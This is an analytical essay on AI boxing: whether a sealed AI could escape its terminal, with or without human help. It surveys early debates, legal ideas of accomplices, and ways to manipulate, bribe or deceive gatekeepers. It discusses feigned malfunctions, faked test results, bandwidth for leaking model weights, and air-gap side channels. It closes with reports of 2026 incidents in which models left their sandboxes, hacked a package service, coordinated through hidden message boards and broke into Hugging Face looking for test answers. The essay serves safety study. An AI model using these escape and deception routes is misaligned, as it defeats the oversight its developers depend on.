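# Whether an AI confined to a text terminal would need human help to escape

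## The sealed computer with a text terminal, and the argument that it cannot hold

In writing on AI safety, a box is an arrangement that physically seals an AI's computer off from the world except for a chosen channel. In the simplest version, the computer sits alone in a locked room with no cable or radio link to any other machine, and people communicate with the AI through a text terminal, a screen and keyboard that carry only written characters. A person who talks with the boxed AI and has the power to release it is called a gatekeeper.

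In *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a wiki entry on a discussion site for alignment researchers, Bloom and Multicore divide the problem into keeping the AI from interacting with the world and keeping it from convincing its builders to let it out. They consider success unlikely in the long run. The stronger confinement argument is that no box made by humans can hold a sufficiently capable AI that people talk to.

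"Sufficiently capable" usually means a superintelligence, an AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, including persuasion. The idea goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". If persuading people is an intellectual activity, such a machine would be better at it than any human. It might still fail to persuade a given person to do a given thing, since even the best human persuaders sometimes fail.

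### Why anyone would want a box

Confining an AI to a box appeals to people who want to observe it before they trust it, or who want its answers without giving it free access to the world. Much of the early debate took place on the Extropians mailing list, whose members were interested in the far future of technology. The economist Robin Hanson suggested there that people create many AIs, watch how they treated each other in contained environments, and repeatedly select those that appeared to behave morally. Billy Brown (1998) quoted and answered the proposal in *RE: Singularity: AI Morality*. Under Hanson's scheme, the gatekeepers deliberately open the box once an AI's behavior seems stably good, so an AI that behaved well only to get out would just have to wait.

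James Rogers, another subscriber, defended boxes as a way to get work done. Dan Fabulich (2000), in *Re: Let's hear Eugene's ideas*, quoted him as saying that he had not yet seen a convincing argument that controlled growth of an AI was infeasible, because an AI has to obey the same physics and mathematics as everyone else. Rogers would have put hard limits on the AI's resources until safeguards were ready, and thought that an AI running below its potential would still be extraordinarily useful.

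In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to run a program so that it could send information only to its caller, the program that invoked it. With a boxed AI, the exception for the caller is the first problem, because the caller is now a human and the AI may tell that human anything.

### Drexler's proposal and Vinge's prisoner

In the 1980s, Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed confining advanced AI. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge summarized the idea, citing Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Drexler expected superhuman intelligences in the near future and thought they would threaten humanity's position. But he also thought people could confine them physically or with rules, then examine their results and use them safely.

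Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, called confinement "intrinsically impractical". For physical confinement, he asked readers to imagine being shut in their house, with only limited data access to masters outside who think a million times more slowly than they do. He had little doubt that within some years of your own time you could come up with "helpful advice" that would "incidentally set you free".

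The prisoner in this story is no cleverer than the reader and has only the advantage of more time to think. At a ratio of a million to one, a year for the prisoner takes about 32 seconds outside, and an hour outside is 114 years for the prisoner. Someone with a century to compose each reply could draft it thousands of times, look for every way the masters might misread it, and plan for each of their likely answers.

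The same difference in speed also works against the prisoner, though Vinge did not discuss this. A sentence that a master types in ten seconds takes almost four months of the prisoner's time to arrive. He can think about it for as long as he likes, but he gets no more sentences than a slow prisoner would, and so has little more evidence about what his masters are like. He also has to wait for them to act, so although he might have a plan within years, carrying it out would take centuries of his time. Ten years for him is little more than five minutes outside, which is hardly enough for anyone to read his advice, let alone follow it.

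Vinge published two wordings of the argument, and only the first implies that the prisoner needs human help. "Helpful advice" works only if a master follows it, though the master need not realize what will result. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the slightly changed text that appeared in *Whole Earth Review* that winter, says instead that the prisoner could find "a way to escape", which could mean exploiting either a weakness in the prison or a gullible master.

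Vinge called a mind of this kind, human in quality but much faster, "weakly superhuman". He thought it would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time. Strong superhumanity would be a difference in the quality of mind, which he found hard to describe. He imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. The same doubt applies to the confined AI, since speed alone may not make an average talker irresistible. Vinge's case for escape therefore assumes that ordinary human cunning is sufficient, given enough time.

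Drexler's other option was to build rules into the AI's mind. Vinge argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make the AI plainly less able than one without them, so human competition would favor the more dangerous models.

When this debate began, AI was rudimentary, so the participants had no example to study and had to extrapolate from human thinking. Vinge's prisoner is one such extrapolation. Many years later, in the talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) urged his audience to rethink the old models of superintelligence in light of the AI systems that by then existed.

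### One day on the Extropians list

The argument took its familiar form on December 9, 1998, in a thread that had started with the question of how to make an AI moral. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had recommended choosing a superintelligence's values wisely rather than coercing it: "If nobody wants to commit crimes, you don't need any police." In the same thread, *RE: Singularity: AI Morality*, Brown (1998) told Bostrom and others to trust the programmers about programming. Brown wrote that nobody knew how to build a superhuman AI directly. People could at most make something that might evolve into one on its own, and he thought the plan was impossible for such a system, even in theory.

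If nobody could choose the AI's values, the obvious fallback was to confine it. Brian Atkins asked whether the mailing list had ever discussed secure containment. He found it a little far-fetched that a superintelligence would break out whatever anyone did, as many subscribers seemed to believe. He received three answers within forty minutes.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, replied first. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity: AI Morality (AI containment)*, gave four reasons for doubt:

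- Software has flaws. Sun Microsystems had designed the programming language Java with security in mind, and had still had to announce a hole in it.
- Human minds have flaws too. Evolution shaped people to resist persuasion by other people, and a mind that fully understood the machinery of persuasion could exploit what that left open.
- Even perfect software runs on physical hardware, and a sufficiently intelligent AI might find useful effects there that look like noise to humans.
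- Security costs speed. Yudkowsky guessed that reasonable protection might slow an AI a thousandfold, enough to let less scrupulous groups get there ten years earlier.

Two of these reasons, the software flaws and the hardware effects, involve no human help. Where a person is involved, he wrote that the AI "only needs one human to create an opening", which it could then widen by other methods. On this view, a small lapse by that person would be enough.

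Yudkowsky allowed that "no matter what you do" was perhaps extreme and that there was a 5% chance nothing would go wrong, but he argued that no sane person would bet the planet on that chance.

Fabulich (1998), in the same thread, made an argument that did not depend on hacking. He argued that a superintelligence would work out that it was in a box and that people could let it out. It would then only have to convince a few of them, and "eventually, it will succeed". He gave no reason why it would eventually succeed, but he seems to have thought it obvious that a superior talker with unlimited attempts must do so.

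The third answer, a list in Brown's *RE: Singularity: AI Morality (AI containment)* (1998), began with software. Brown wrote that nobody had ever achieved perfect containment even for programs that humans wrote, and that a superintelligence would need faster machines running far more complex programs and would be a better programmer than its guards. Even if the software enclosure were perfectly secure, Brown argued, people would have to talk to the AI to have any idea what it was like, and it could use that contact to persuade or bribe one of them. It could also give away valuable programs that contained seeds of itself, or appeal to the public through reporters. It could go to court, claiming to be a person whom its owners kept as a slave, and Brown thought this claim would be easy to make because it would be true. He added that he had come up with the list in fifteen minutes and was only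 human.

Brown's routes depend on different kinds of people. Someone who takes a bribe knows he is doing wrong, a user who runs a program received as a gift may not suspect anything, and a judge who orders the AI's release openly does what she believes is right. Strict rules for the staff would guard against the bribe and perhaps the gift, but not against a court order.

Atkins (1998) was not persuaded and, in a reply to Brown, described what is in effect the sealed box of later discussions. A large corporation builds a superintelligence as a slave to help it take down its rivals. The facility has no connection to the internet or to other computers, the room is physically secure, and the people who deal with the AI follow strict procedures. Atkins suggested that this should hold, barring a silly television plot device or some wild discovery in physics.

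Isolation addresses much of the worry about software, since a program that breaks out of its enclosure inside the machine still has no network to escape through. But people still work with the machine, and the corporation still wants to use it to beat its rivals. Brown (1998), replying to Atkins, endorsed Yudkowsky's list and asked, "what are you going to have it do?" To gain any advantage from the superintelligence it paid for, the company has to take something out of the room and use it, whether that is a program, a design or a business plan.

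### The Linux box and the "fair fight"

A year later another subscriber, Ken Clements, reported that he and others had found a way around every measure they could think of against a runaway AI. Yudkowsky replied on December 13, 1999, in *Re: purpose of AIs*. He imagined a "mild transhuman" that had sixteen times the processing power of a human and was four times as smart as he was. In his scenario, it ran on an isolated Linux computer, inside a Java program that sent output only to a text terminal, and he was as firmly resolved as possible not to let it out.

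On those terms, he wrote, "it might be a fair fight", a concession that later retellings of the argument easily leave out. But he also said he would lose in the end if the AI could talk to him and he did not simply smash the machine with a sledgehammer.

The AI's chance of escape depends on how likely the gatekeeper is to use the sledgehammer rather than release it. Suppose that each conversation has some small chance *p* of ending in release and some chance *q* of ending with the gatekeeper destroying the machine, and that otherwise the talks go on. The AI's overall chance of getting out is then *p*/(*p* + *q*). If the gatekeeper never destroys the machine, *q* is zero and the AI gets out sooner or later, however small *p* is, which is what Fabulich means by "eventually". If the gatekeeper is ten times as likely to destroy the machine as to release the AI, the AI's chance falls to one in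 eleven. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the fight is fair and the AI's chance is one in two.

The sum assumes that *p* and *q* stay the same from one conversation to the next, but Yudkowsky expected a good manipulator to change them. He believed that he knew enough cognitive science to notice anything odd happening to his own mind and smash the machine in time. The outcome then depended on whether the AI could wear away his determination to destroy it, in steps too small to notice, before he realized he was losing it. He thought either side could win against the mild transhuman, but he gave himself no chance against a "Power", his term for a being far beyond human level. In 2002 he began to test such claims in role-play games, with a person playing the AI.

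Yudkowsky later warned about AI, but he ended this message by writing that in real life he would let the AI out at once, because he was its friend and letting it out was the correct thing to do. He suspected that anyone with enough self-awareness to put up a fight would agree. A gatekeeper who thinks like that hardly needs persuading, so whether the AI gets out depends on who the builders choose as gatekeeper as well as on how clever the AI is.

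### The argument in four premises

Put in order, the reasoning in these texts comes to this:

1. A sealed AI can affect the world only through faults in the box or through people who read its text.
2. A box worth having has people who read and act on that text.
3. A capable enough AI can get at least one of them to help.
4. A person with the right access can defeat any barrier humans build.

So no such box holds.

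"Faults in the box" must here include the physical side effects that worried Yudkowsky as well as software errors. The conclusion does not depend on this premise, because the box fails even without a fault if people act on the text, one of them will help, and a person can defeat any barrier. But the premise does determine whether the AI needs human help. The AI needs it only if the machine has no flaw that it can use alone to escape.

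Brown gave the best support for premise 2 when he remarked that nobody can learn what an AI is like without contact and asked what the corporation would do with its prisoner. The argument depends most on premise 3, that the AI will win someone over, which had the least evidence in the 1990s. Vinge offered an analogy, Fabulich made an assertion, and Yudkowsky predicted how he himself would fare, with an exception for mildly superhuman AIs and determined gatekeepers.

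There is a gap between premise 4 and the premise before it, although premise 4 sounds like common sense, since people build jails and hold the keys. Fabulich took it for granted in half a sentence. The AI needs *somebody* to help, and the barrier gives way to somebody *with the right access*, but these may be two different people. A night cleaner who would do anything for the AI may be unable to open a single door. Yudkowsky answered that a small opening can be widened, so that one helper leads to the next. That may be so, but it is a further claim that depends on how the builders have divided up access.

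The argument could be sound even if nobody ever built such a box. Yudkowsky called the isolated Linux machine "fairly unrealistic" for the first superhuman AI, which he expected to run on a supercomputer such as IBM's Blue Gene or on the pooled computers of distributed.net, a volunteer network. His worry about speed is another reason to doubt that anyone would build one, because a group that seals off its AI may lose the race to a group that does not. Rogers would have replied that a constrained AI is still valuable enough to build.

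## What counts as an escape, and who counts as an accomplice

Brown's list of ways out of the box included bribes, gifts of software and court orders, which require quite different things from the people outside. Whether an AI needs human help to escape depends on what counts as an escape and what counts as help.

### Copying, wider access and influence

An AI escapes by copying when its program starts running on a machine outside the box, and destroying the original machine then no longer stops it. The AI needs a path out and an outside machine able to run it, and people may supply the path without meaning to. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) expected that an AI which guessed there was a world beyond its test environment would probably want to influence it, for instance by putting copies of itself on other computers. They also warned that an air gap,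 the absence of any network connection between a computer and other machines, is harder to maintain than it looks, because developers may create unintended connections to get around technical problems. An engineer who runs a cable across the room to fix a slow backup may have given all the human help that copying requires.

An AI escapes by wider access when it stays on its machine but someone gives it a freer channel, such as a network link. In *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, Hippke and Learned (2018) imagined that a message from extraterrestrials contained an AI, and that people ran it on a computer in a box on the moon, with fusion bombs ready to end the experiment. At night the AI talks to a guard whose daughter is dying of cancer and offers him the cure "for the small price of...". The paper doesn't name the price, but it could be a network link.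 Wider access takes one person who controls the channel, and it lasts only if other people don't notice or object, since the AI is still on the same machine and someone can cut the link again.

In the remaining case, influence without escape, the AI stays sealed while people outside carry out its plans. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) describes an AI that remains contained but ends up effectively in control. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) gives the example of an AI that officially only advises a corporation, but whose advice has never been wrong, and nobody wants to risk their job by going against it. This AI can have influence without a cable or a disloyal guard, but it needs many people to keep following its advice and loses its power if they stop.

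Whether influence counts as escape depends on what the box was for. An AI that steers events without leaving its machine has defeated a box meant to prevent such influence, but not one meant only to keep the program on that machine. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, pointed out that an oracle, an AI built only to answer questions, can still affect the world through its answers even if perfect boxing blocks every other route.

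Armstrong and O'Rourke also put escape into a small mathematical model. The AI chooses one output from a list *o*₁, *o*₂, …, *o*ₙ, *e*. Any of the outputs *o* ends the episode, while *e* eventually leads to the AI's release. If the AI gets its highest reward for escaping, it chooses *e*. They deliberately made the pessimistic assumption that such an output exists and did not try to prove it. Their *e* may be a bribe, a blackmail threat or a correct answer whose side effects lead to release years later. Treating these as a single output simplifies the mathematics but leaves out how much each requires of the people who read it.

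### Accomplices and innocent agents

Criminal law has long distinguished people who knowingly help with a crime from people whom a criminal merely uses. An Oxford University Press textbook summary defines an accomplice as someone who intentionally assists, encourages or causes another person to commit an offense, intending that the person will commit it. The other person must then commit the offense. *Participating in Crime* (2007), a Law Commission report on the law of England and Wales, gives the example of a security guard who deliberately leaves a door unlocked so that burglars can get in. A guard who leaves a door unlocked so that an AI can get out is an accomplice in the same sense.

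An innocent agent is a person who is unknowingly used to commit someone else's crime. In the standard example, a sender asks a messenger to deliver a package without telling him that it contains a bomb. The messenger delivers it and the bomb kills the recipient, as the sender hoped. The sender is guilty of murder as the principal offender, just as if he had carried the package himself, and the messenger has committed no crime.

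Someone who relies on an innocent agent may have very little control over what happens. The Australian Attorney-General's Department's *11.3 Innocent agency*, part of a guide for legal practitioners, recounts the 1840 English case of *Michael*. A mother gave a nurse a vial of poison, told her it was medicine and asked her to give it to the baby. The nurse did not, but her five-year-old son found the vial and gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was still guilty of murder. An AI's plan might likewise succeed through somebody it never addressed, but a plan that depends on such luck will usually fail.

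The same guide quotes the legal scholar J. C. Smith, who concluded that procuring an act (bringing it about) "requires causation but not consensus", whereas abetting or counseling it requires consensus but not causation. An AI that uses an innocent agent only has to cause an act, but to gain an accomplice it has to bring about some kind of agreement.

Another reason for the distinction comes from a 1985 article by the legal scholar Sanford Kadish. As Capps explains it in a University of Chicago dissertation, another agent's voluntary act breaks the chain of causes. If one person's conduct leads to a crime only through someone else's free choice, the crime belongs to the person who made the choice. On this view, a guard who decides to release the AI is not a mere tool because, unlike the messenger with the parcel, he had that decision to make and could have decided otherwise. Anyone who predicts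 that he will open the box is predicting a free decision.

Legal roles do not fit an AI's escape exactly. A guard who flips the switch at the AI's urging performs the forbidden act himself, so a lawyer might call him the principal and the AI his accomplice. Here it is simpler to classify people by what they know and intend. A helper is any person whose acts further an escape. An accomplice is a helper who knows that the act furthers an escape and intends it to. An unwitting helper does not know that the act furthers an escape.

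### The people an AI might use

The kinds of helper have different motives and are relevant to different premises of the confinement argument. In the table, influence counts as a form of escape.

| Helper | Reason for acting | Knows the act furthers an escape? | Premise it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convinced accomplice | Believes the AI should be free | Yes | 3: whether the AI can win someone over |
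| Bribed accomplice | Wants what the AI offers | Yes | 3: whether the AI has anything to pay with |
| Coerced accomplice | Fears what the AI threatens | Yes | 1 and 3: whether a sealed AI can make good on a threat |
| Unwitting helper | Has a false or incomplete picture | No | 3, with "help" in its weakest sense |
| Ordinary user | Finds the advice useful | Usually not | 2: whether people act on the text |
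| Releasing authority | Decides openly that release is right | Yes | 4: whether someone can open the box |

All of them except the ordinary user also depend on premise 4, since each needs the right access.

The AI may not have to do much to gain an accomplice who believes in releasing it. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) warned in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* that an employee might release an AI for ideological reasons, and such a person could already be persuaded before dealing with the AI. Sotala added that a designer might come to see the AI as something like a child that deserved to act for itself, even while knowing it could not suffer.

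An AI confined to a terminal can bribe people only with something it can deliver through the terminal, which in practice means information. Such a bribe can be hard to distinguish from an ordinary trade. Hippke and Learned also imagined an AI that offers researchers a cure for cancer in return for 10% more computing capacity. They thought it would seem rational to accept, but that the researchers would then be trading with the AI, with no clear limit. If the whole team agrees to the 10% in an open meeting, nobody has betrayed anyone, but a series of such trades could lead to an arrangement that the team would have refused at the start.

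A coerced helper is still an accomplice, though one most people would forgive. In the Law Commission's example, a man commits theft because someone has threatened to cut off his child's fingers. He has a complete defense, but he still intended the theft. Similarly, a guard who gives in to blackmail knowingly and intentionally lets the AI out. A sealed AI would struggle to threaten anyone, since it would need somebody outside to hurt people or publish their secrets. A frightened guard also knows that something is wrong and may report it, while an unwitting helper has no reason to.

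Unwitting helpers need not be careless. Babcock and colleagues noted in 2017 that acts that release an AI can look harmless or unrelated, especially to non-experts who do not see why it matters what they plug in. Some of these helpers know that they are doing something wrong but not how wrong it is. The Law Commission described a man who fires a gun at someone with a weak heart to frighten him, believing a friend who said it was loaded with blanks when the friend had loaded it with live rounds. The engineer with the cable is in a similar position if he knowingly breaks a rule about connections to save an afternoon's work.

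An ordinary user may act on an AI's advice without being deceived about anything. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, lists simple dependence on an oracle as a danger separate from traps and manipulation. Sotala mentioned robots that locate enemy snipers and point them out to soldiers. Soldiers who have come to trust such a robot are in a sense carrying out its orders. Vinge's "helpful advice" also works through people who trust what they are told, at least until the advice sets the prisoner free.

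A company, court or government in charge of the AI's confinement could choose to release it, and then no one would have to defeat the barrier. Sotala's list of possible reasons includes competition, moral concern, confidence that the AI is safe, and desperation. A dying person, or the losing side in a war, might rationally free a dangerous AI if the alternative were near-certain death. Hippke and Learned thought that news of a secret AI could leak, that a movement could form to free it, and that a democratic government might be unable to resist a majority in favor of release.

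### Hard cases

Hippke and Learned also asked what people should do if the cure for cancer turned out to be a blueprint for microscopic robots that nobody understood. A scientist who builds the robots is an ordinary user following good advice if they only cure cancer, but an unwitting helper in an escape by wider access if they also set up a radio link for the AI. Her actions and thoughts are the same in both cases, so neither she nor anyone watching her could tell at the time which she was.

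She might also suspect a trick and build the robots anyway. The Law Commission discussed a shop assistant who sells a baseball bat to a customer he believes will probably attack someone with it. The case law at the time suggested that the assistant was guilty of the assault. The Commission thought this too harsh, because he did not intend the attack, and recommended convicting him of a lesser offense. By that standard, the suspicious scientist is not an accomplice, though she still bears some blame. People in her position matter in practice because, unlike the messenger with the parcel, they already have doubts, and a colleague or a rule could prompt them to act on those doubts.

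The technician's case is different because he may never talk to the AI. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) lists ways out of containment, drawing on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In one, the AI feigns a malfunction so that people temporarily disable the containment. A technician who reconnects the machine to find the fault knows that he is making a connection but not that the fault is fake, so he is an unwitting helper. Premise 1 of the confinement argument allows for faults in the box and for people who read the AI's text, but it leaves out this technician, who has read nothing and is responding to how the machine behaves. The premise should cover anyone who acts on anything the machine does.

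Yudkowsky's story "That Alien Message" (2008) puts humanity in the box. Stars begin to change in brightness, one each second, in a pattern aimed at Earth. A population far more intelligent than today's studies the pattern for generations and concludes that its universe is a simulation on someone else's computer, and that the simulation's makers are trying to teach people to say "rock". The makers are slow and not very bright. Once the humans can signal back, they pretend to be stupid too, study their hosts' psychology and persuade them to grant access to their internet. They then find an unsuspecting individual outside, supply a plausible story and some money, and have this stranger mix some vials that arrive in the mail. The mixture assembles itself into tiny machines that build more machines, and humanity can finally act at a reasonable speed. The escape takes three of the hosts' days and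 half a billion human years, a ratio of about sixty billion to one, compared with a million to one for Vinge's prisoner.

Nobody outside is an accomplice in this story. The hosts know that they are granting access but not how capable their prisoners are. The stranger takes money, as a bribed accomplice would, but doesn't know what the money is for. Still, the prisoners could not have escaped if the hosts had refused the connection, and the story leaves open what they would have done if the stranger had thrown the vials away. The story is weak evidence that an AI could do the same, since Yudkowsky made the hosts dim and gave them laboratories that fill remote orders. He wrote it mainly to argue that a superior mind could infer far more from a little data than people suppose. It does establish that escaping through helpers who don't understand what they are helping to do is a coherent idea.

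The last case is a board that votes to connect an AI after years of successful tests. Its members act knowingly and intentionally, so they meet the definition of accomplices, even if the word wrongly suggests a crime. If the AI is as trustworthy as the tests indicate, the box has served its purpose, much as Hanson hoped such environments would, and the vote does not support the claim that boxes cannot contain an AI.

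It is hard to know whether the evidence is good. Babcock and colleagues argued in 2016 that an AI that knows people are testing it will probably want to pass, even if it lacks the property they are testing for. If it has faked its results, the board resembles a man in another of the Law Commission's examples, who fetches something from a house because a liar has told him that the owner agreed. The law can treat him as an innocent agent because he knows that he is taking the item but not that he is helping to steal it. The deceived board likewise knows that it is opening the box but is wrong about what is inside, so it is an unwitting helper despite its authority.

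### Needing acts and needing accomplices

An AI needs a human act to escape if it can get out only when some person does something that furthers the escape. It needs a human accomplice if that person must also know they are furthering the escape and intend to do so. An AI that needs an accomplice therefore needs a human act, but it could need a human act without needing an accomplice, so the claim that it needs an accomplice is much stronger. A single workable route through a deceived technician would refute that claim, while only a route that involves no human act would refute the claim that it needs one.

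The difference between knowing and unwitting help also affects how likely an escape is. Barrett and Baum arranged the routes in a fault tree, a diagram in which containment fails if any one of several branches does, and left out probabilities because so many were highly uncertain. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that twenty people work around a box and that each, independently of the others, has a 1% chance over some period of knowingly helping the AI and a 10% chance of helping it by mistake. The chance of at least one accomplice is then 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, and the chance of at least one unwitting helper is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Real colleagues are not independent, since they share training and rumors, and not every mistake would be enough for an escape. But wherever mistakes are more common than betrayals, a box that is fairly safe from accomplices may still be quite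 unsafe because of mistakes.

In premise 3, "help" must therefore include help that the helper does not recognize. Someone who is certain he would never be an AI's accomplice could still release it unknowingly by acting on a false fault report or building a design with a hidden function. Babcock and colleagues noted in 2017 that role-play experiments had given some data on how an AI might persuade people to open a container deliberately, but that nobody had explored how it might get them to open one by accident.

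An unwitting helper, however, does one thing, perhaps not quite as the AI intended, and has no reason to tell it what happened, whereas an accomplice can describe the locks, report what went wrong and try again. This is a serious drawback because the AI has to predict what the act will lead to in a world it knows only from inside its box, and a mistake may alert its keepers. Using an unwitting helper takes less persuasion than recruiting an accomplice, but it may take much more knowledge of the outside world.

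## Whether anything could get out with no human help

An AI that escaped through a fault in the box would need no human help, deliberate or unwitting. Premise 1 of the confinement argument leaves open whether any such faults exist.

It makes sense to count as human help only what people do once the AI is running, and to treat a weakness that was there from the start as a fault in the box. Every fault has a human cause, because people designed the chips, wrote the software and plugged in the cables. If that counted as help, no machine could ever escape without it and the question would be trivial.

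### What fits through a terminal

The terminal is the one channel the builders leave open on purpose. A person reads about 240 words a minute, and an English word averages about six characters, including the space after it, so a reader takes in about 24 characters a second. In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess a text letter by letter. They were right so often that he estimated English carries about one bit per character. A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A reader therefore takes in about 24 bits a second.

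A large language model consists mainly of its parameters, or weights, the numbers that training has adjusted. A trillion parameters at 8 bits each make 8 trillion bits, or one terabyte. To read them all off the screen would take

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 24 bits per second ≈ 3.3 × 10¹¹ seconds ≈ 10,600 years.

The AI could fit more information into each character than English does. A random string of letters, digits and symbols carries up to about 6.6 bits per character, but nobody can read such a string at 240 words a minute. A typist who copied the output without error at five characters a second, day and night, would need about 7,700 years.

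A recording device would be faster. At 9,600 bits a second, a common speed for older terminals, copying the whole model would take about 26 years. A model with one billion parameters at 4 bits each would take under five days. Today's models of that size are far weaker than the largest ones, but nobody knows how small a superintelligence could be. The transfer time is therefore an obstacle to copying a large model of the present kind, but not necessarily to copying other AIs.

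By contrast, someone who can reach the machine itself could fill a pocket-sized one-terabyte drive in about 33 minutes at 500 megabytes a second. A gigabit-per-second network link would carry the same data in a little over two hours. For a large model, then, escape by copying realistically requires a network or a person with a drive.

The other kinds of escape need far less capacity. A plan of 500 words is about 3,000 characters, which someone can read in two minutes, and a program of 10,000 characters takes about half an hour to type in. Despite Brown's fears about seeds, a program that short could not contain a trillion parameters, but it could connect to a machine that does.

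An AI could communicate through a much narrower channel than a text terminal. In *Isolated AI with no chat whatsoever*, a LessWrong forum thread, one participant imagined an AI whose only output was its chess moves, and which used them to offer its services to anyone who would let it win more often. A typical position allows about 30 legal moves, so each move can carry almost five bits of information, and a 40-move game can carry about 200. That is enough for an offer of about 30 words, provided the AI can choose bad moves and its opponent knows the code.

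Text on a screen has no effect on the world until a person, or a device that a person has attached, acts on it. An AI could therefore use the terminal only to get human help. To escape without that help, it would have to use something the builders did not intend as an output.

### Signals across an air gap

A running computer gives off heat, sound and radio waves, and its power use varies with its workload. A program can deliberately vary all of these by changing the workload. Mordechai Guri and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel have measured how much information can leave an air-gapped computer this way. The table gives the top rates from four of their papers, published between 2014 and 2018, and how long a 500-word message (3,000 bits) and a trillion-parameter model would take to send at each rate.

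| Emission | Highest published rate | 500-word message | Whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 8 bits an hour | 16 days | 114 million years |
| Fan noise | 900 bits an hour | 3.3 hours | 1 million years |
| Radio waves | 480 bits a second | 6 seconds | 530 years |
| Power use | 1,000 bits a second | 3 seconds | 250 years |

These are best cases, over short distances or with a direct tap on the power cable. Even then, an AI could not copy out a large model, but it could easily send a message.

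But someone has to receive the message. In each of these experiments, the researchers had set up a phone, a second computer or a measuring device outside, running software written to detect the signal. This suits espionage, where a spy plants a program on the isolated machine and waits nearby for the secrets. A boxed AI has nobody waiting outside, and anyone who installed a receiver for it would be giving it human help.

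The AI might avoid this problem if a suitable receiver were already in range. The person who started the LessWrong thread imagined a computer with no conventional output, not even a screen, and suggested that the AI could use its power cable as an antenna to reach a wireless device. For that to work, hardware not built as a transmitter would have to produce a signal in exactly the right form, and the device would have to accept instructions from an unknown sender. Guri's experiments did not attempt this, because they used receivers prepared in advance. Other participants in the thread doubted that much of a signal would get past the filters in a power supply or stand out from the noise of other computers. One expected the power company's records to reveal a "few bits a month that no one would extract".

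The better argument in the thread was that real machines are seldom as isolated as their owners think. One participant, a programmer, said a text-only channel was not feasible on commercial hardware, because the builders would discover an undocumented Bluetooth chip on a circuit board or a wireless mouse adapter that also handled Wi-Fi. Custom hardware might avoid this, but he expected it to cost hundreds of millions of dollars and put the project far behind less cautious competitors.

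Another participant asked why a lead-lined vault or a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves, would not solve the problem. The programmer answered that power lines would still pass through the walls and that people would carry electronics in and out. The reply was to put a generator inside, add an airlock and ban the electronics. This exchange favors the vault, at least on the physics. A forgotten wireless chip does no harm inside a metal shell if it has no other device to connect to, and the remaining objections concern money and staff behavior. If staff bring in a phone against the rules, the AI has had human help.

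### The appeal to unknown physics

One participant in *Isolated AI with no chat whatsoever* thought a superintelligence might get out by "physical phenomena we're completely unaware of", and admitted that this could also be called magic. Yudkowsky's 1998 remark about useful effects that look like noise to humans was more modest, and some evidence supports it.

In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described an experiment in which a program imitating evolution tried out electronic circuits, keeping and varying those that came closest to producing a steady oscillation. One successful circuit used the tracks on its circuit board as an antenna and picked up radio waves from a nearby computer, instead of generating the oscillation itself. The search found this solution without being directed to build a radio. The physics was familiar, though, and the circuit received a signal that was already there,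 which is easier than sending one to a device that will act on it.

The claim that an AI could escape using unknown physics goes much further. In its favor, a jailer in 1850 who checked a room for wires would not have thought of radio. But physicists now understand the behavior of ordinary matter at the temperatures and energies inside a computer extremely well, and they look for new effects in particle accelerators and distant galaxies because they no longer find them under everyday conditions. The AI would have to discover the effect using only its own circuits, and something outside the computer would have to respond to it usefully.

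Another participant also pointed out that the same objection applies to an AI whose designers have proved it friendly, since an unknown phenomenon could invalidate that proof as easily as it could let an AI out of a vault. Nobody can show that the chance of this is zero, and even a small chance matters with a machine that could endanger everyone. But that chance is a poor reason to expect that a sealed AI would escape without human help.

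### Models that left their sandboxes in 2026

An AI might also escape through software faults, without human help. Yudkowsky and Brown put these first in their lists in 1998, but at the time they could only extrapolate from flaws that human programmers had left in their programs. In 2026, several companies reported that their own models had got past the restrictions on a test environment or had found that the restrictions were missing.

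The first of these reports came in April, when Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described a test of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The model was working in a secured sandbox, a restricted software environment from which it could reach only a few predetermined network services. A simulated user told it to try to escape and find a way to message the researcher in charge. It gained broad internet access and emailed the researcher, who was in a park and not expecting the message. Without being asked, the model also posted details of what it had done on several obscure public websites.

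In this case, the tester gave the model a reason to get out, but the model widened an existing, narrow network path without human help. Anthropic added that this was not a full escape from containment. The weights were on a separate system, and the model had shown no ability to reach them.

Three months later, models at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, left a sandbox when nobody had told them to. The company was measuring how well they could attack software, using a set of 898 problems called ExploitGym, and had reduced the models' usual safeguards to see their full ability. The sandbox had no direct internet access, but the models could install software packages from an internal service that did. OpenAI (2026) reported that the models found a previously unknown flaw in the service and used it to get online. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models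 and datasets, to look for the answers to the test.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the events back to May. The agents were separate running copies of a model, each with a task, and were supposed to work alone. On May 12, one of them left a note in the package service asking the others for a missing file, and the service gradually became a message board where agents shared discoveries. One agent got online on May 26. In early July, the agents' activity overloaded the service, and the security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages. By July 8, the agents were online again and had a new message board. They entered Hugging Face's systems on July 11.

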